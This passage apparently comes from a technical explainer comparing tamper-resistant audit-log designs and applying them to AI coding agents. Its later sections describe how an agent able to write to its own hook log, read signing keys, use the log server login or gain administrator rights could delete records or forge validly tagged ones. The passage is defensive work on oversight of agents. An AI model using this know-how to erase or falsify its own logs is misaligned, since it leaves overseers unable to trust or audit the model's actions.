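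HardLog treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that create processes, start programs or change permissions. Before allowing one of these calls, it sends the call's record and everything in its buffer to the device. Other records reach the device within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of ordinary applications by 6.3% on average.

The 200 helpers would trigger at least 400 of these pauses, one for each process creation and one for each program start. Sending a full buffer took about 6 milliseconds, so the pauses could total 2.4 seconds. The real delay would probably be much shorter, because each pause empties the buffer, leaving less to send at the next one.

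When the device is nearly full, HardLog blocks programs from taking any action it would have to record. It therefore fails closed, like a Cursor hook with `failClosed` switched on.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* that 15 milliseconds can be too long to leave new records unprotected. Their system, HitchHiker, uses features of ARM processors to block the operating system's access to new records after a set time of between 0.1 and 1 millisecond. It protects the records in place instead of copying them, and its average overhead was below 6%.

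Protecting each record before the program continues means that no record waits unprotected, but it can slow the program. OmniLog works this way. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it added 52.6% to the running time of the Redis database. The average increase in the original OmniLog study was less than 4%.

| Design | Where it protects records | Time before an intruder can no longer delete them | Special hardware |
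|---|---|---|---|
| WinSeal | Remote server | Typically 0.7–5 ms, with a working network | None |
| Nitro | Local log with encrypted tags | Until someone copies the log to a trusted machine | None |
| HardLog | Separate device | At most 15 ms, and no wait for critical calls | Audit device |
| HitchHiker | Protected memory, then disk | 0.1–1 ms, depending on the setting | ARM processor with suitable features |

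### After an intruder controls the kernel

Once an intruder controls the kernel, no design in the table can ensure that new records are trustworthy. The intruder controls the code that observes events and can omit some or invent others. With access to the current key, the intruder can also give false records valid tags. Ahmad and colleagues ignore all records made after the kernel is compromised, and Zhang and colleagues call them "worthless for forensic analysis".

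An auditor therefore needs to estimate when the intruder took over. If it happened at exactly 10:00 and the tamper window was 5 milliseconds, the remote server should already have every record captured before 9:59:59.995. The intruder could have deleted records from the 5 milliseconds before 10:00. Any record dated after 10:00 could be false, even if its tag is valid.

The protection also depends on the machine being clean when recording begins. WinSeal needs a few seconds to set up its first keys and offers no guarantee if someone already has administrator rights by then. Restarting the recorder on a compromised machine would not make the new records trustworthy.

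### When the agent can write to its own log

These designs assume that an intruder starts with an ordinary account and that only an administrator can reach the recorder. Elastic's local hook log doesn't meet the second assumption, because the agent can usually change it.

An agent could even damage such a log by accident, for example by deleting old log files when a developer asks it to free up disk space. The tamper window lasts until another program copies the record somewhere safe, however quickly the hook wrote the record.

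Adding tags to such a log would only partly protect it. If the hook runs under the agent's account, the agent may be able to read the current key and sign false records from then on. Erasing old keys would still prevent undetected changes to earlier records, but not their deletion.

A remote append-only server protects the records it has received, but it can't verify that new ones are true. If the agent can use the login for that server, it can add false records that nobody working from the agent's machine can later remove. The recorder should therefore run under a separate account, with its keys and server login stored where the agent can't access them.

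This separation fails if the agent can become an administrator. Many developers can run commands with administrator rights, and some have set up their machines to allow this without a password. An agent that runs under such an account already has the access that WinSeal and Nitro assume an intruder must first gain. To get their protection, an organisation has to run the agent under an account without those rights.

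Whoever runs the remote server can also affect the record. In *VCAUSE*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a cloud service that deletes records to save space or gives an investigator incomplete results. Suppose an investigator asks which processes the test run started, and the service returns records for only 150 of the 200 helpers. Even if every returned record had a valid signature, the signatures alone would not show that 50 were missing.

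In VCause, each monitored machine sends the server a signed summary of how its events are connected. When the server answers a question about those connections, it must include a proof that the investigator can check against the summary. Producing a proof for a result with 100,000 items took 49 milliseconds. Overhead was less than 1% on the monitored machines and 3.36% on the server. VCause relies on other tools to protect the records before they leave the machine.
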